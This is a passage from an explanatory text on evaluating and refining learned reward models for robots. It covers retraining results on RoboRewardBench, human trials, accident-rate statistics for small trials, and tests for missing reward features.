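Further training also had mixed effects on reward scores. The researchers trained the RoboReward models on a mixture that included these questions and retested them on RoboRewardBench. On the part built from demonstrations, the error of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.847 to 0.431. On RoboArena, the part with real failures by robot policies, it fell only from 1.089 to 1.046, and the larger model's error rose from 0.996 to 1.018. Lee and colleagues originally reported RoboArena errors of 0.806 and 0.768 for the same two models. The gaps between their results and the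 errors measured here before further training are much larger than the changes that training made on RoboArena, so the way researchers run the test may matter more than the extra training. The *Robo2Process* researchers did not train a robot with the retrained models, so whether they would produce better behaviour is unknown.

### Trials with people

The last check is to let the robot act and have people judge the result. The team should record harmful outcomes separately from the learned reward, because a reward that scores the wrong drawer highly can't be used to detect that mistake. The team should also measure performance separately from satisfaction, since the adaptive robot in the search mission could gain trust without significantly improving the missions.

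Small trials give little information about rare accidents. If a robot completes 20 attempts without hurting anyone, its true accident rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 accident-free attempts. Where serious harm is possible, a team therefore also needs simulations, physical limits on speed and force, and the indifference test, which can show that a reward allows too much risk before anyone is exposed to it.

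### When to change the feedback, features or model

More feedback is worth collecting when several sets of weights still fit the answers but would lead to different actions in states the robot will meet. The new questions should be about those states, such as when the spoon is behind the person's head in the feeding task.

When the reward is missing a feature, people keep disagreeing with the robot in the same kind of situation, however many answers it has. A team can test for a missing feature by showing people pairs of movements with identical feature totals. The reward gives both movements the same return, so it predicts an even split. If people choose the movement that keeps the coffee away from the laptop in 18 of 20 such pairs, the robot needs a feature for the laptop.

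Returning to a simpler reward makes sense when a neural network predicts held-out answers no better than a weighted sum, or when retraining it from a different random start produces different behaviour. The same comparison can show whether state-dependent weights are worth keeping. Removing inputs that should not matter is often a good first step, as it was for Tien and colleagues' reaching robot. When features overlap, Knox and colleagues suggest removing the shared part from one of them. For example, if a car's reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, the collision penalty could cover only harm to people and damage to other property.
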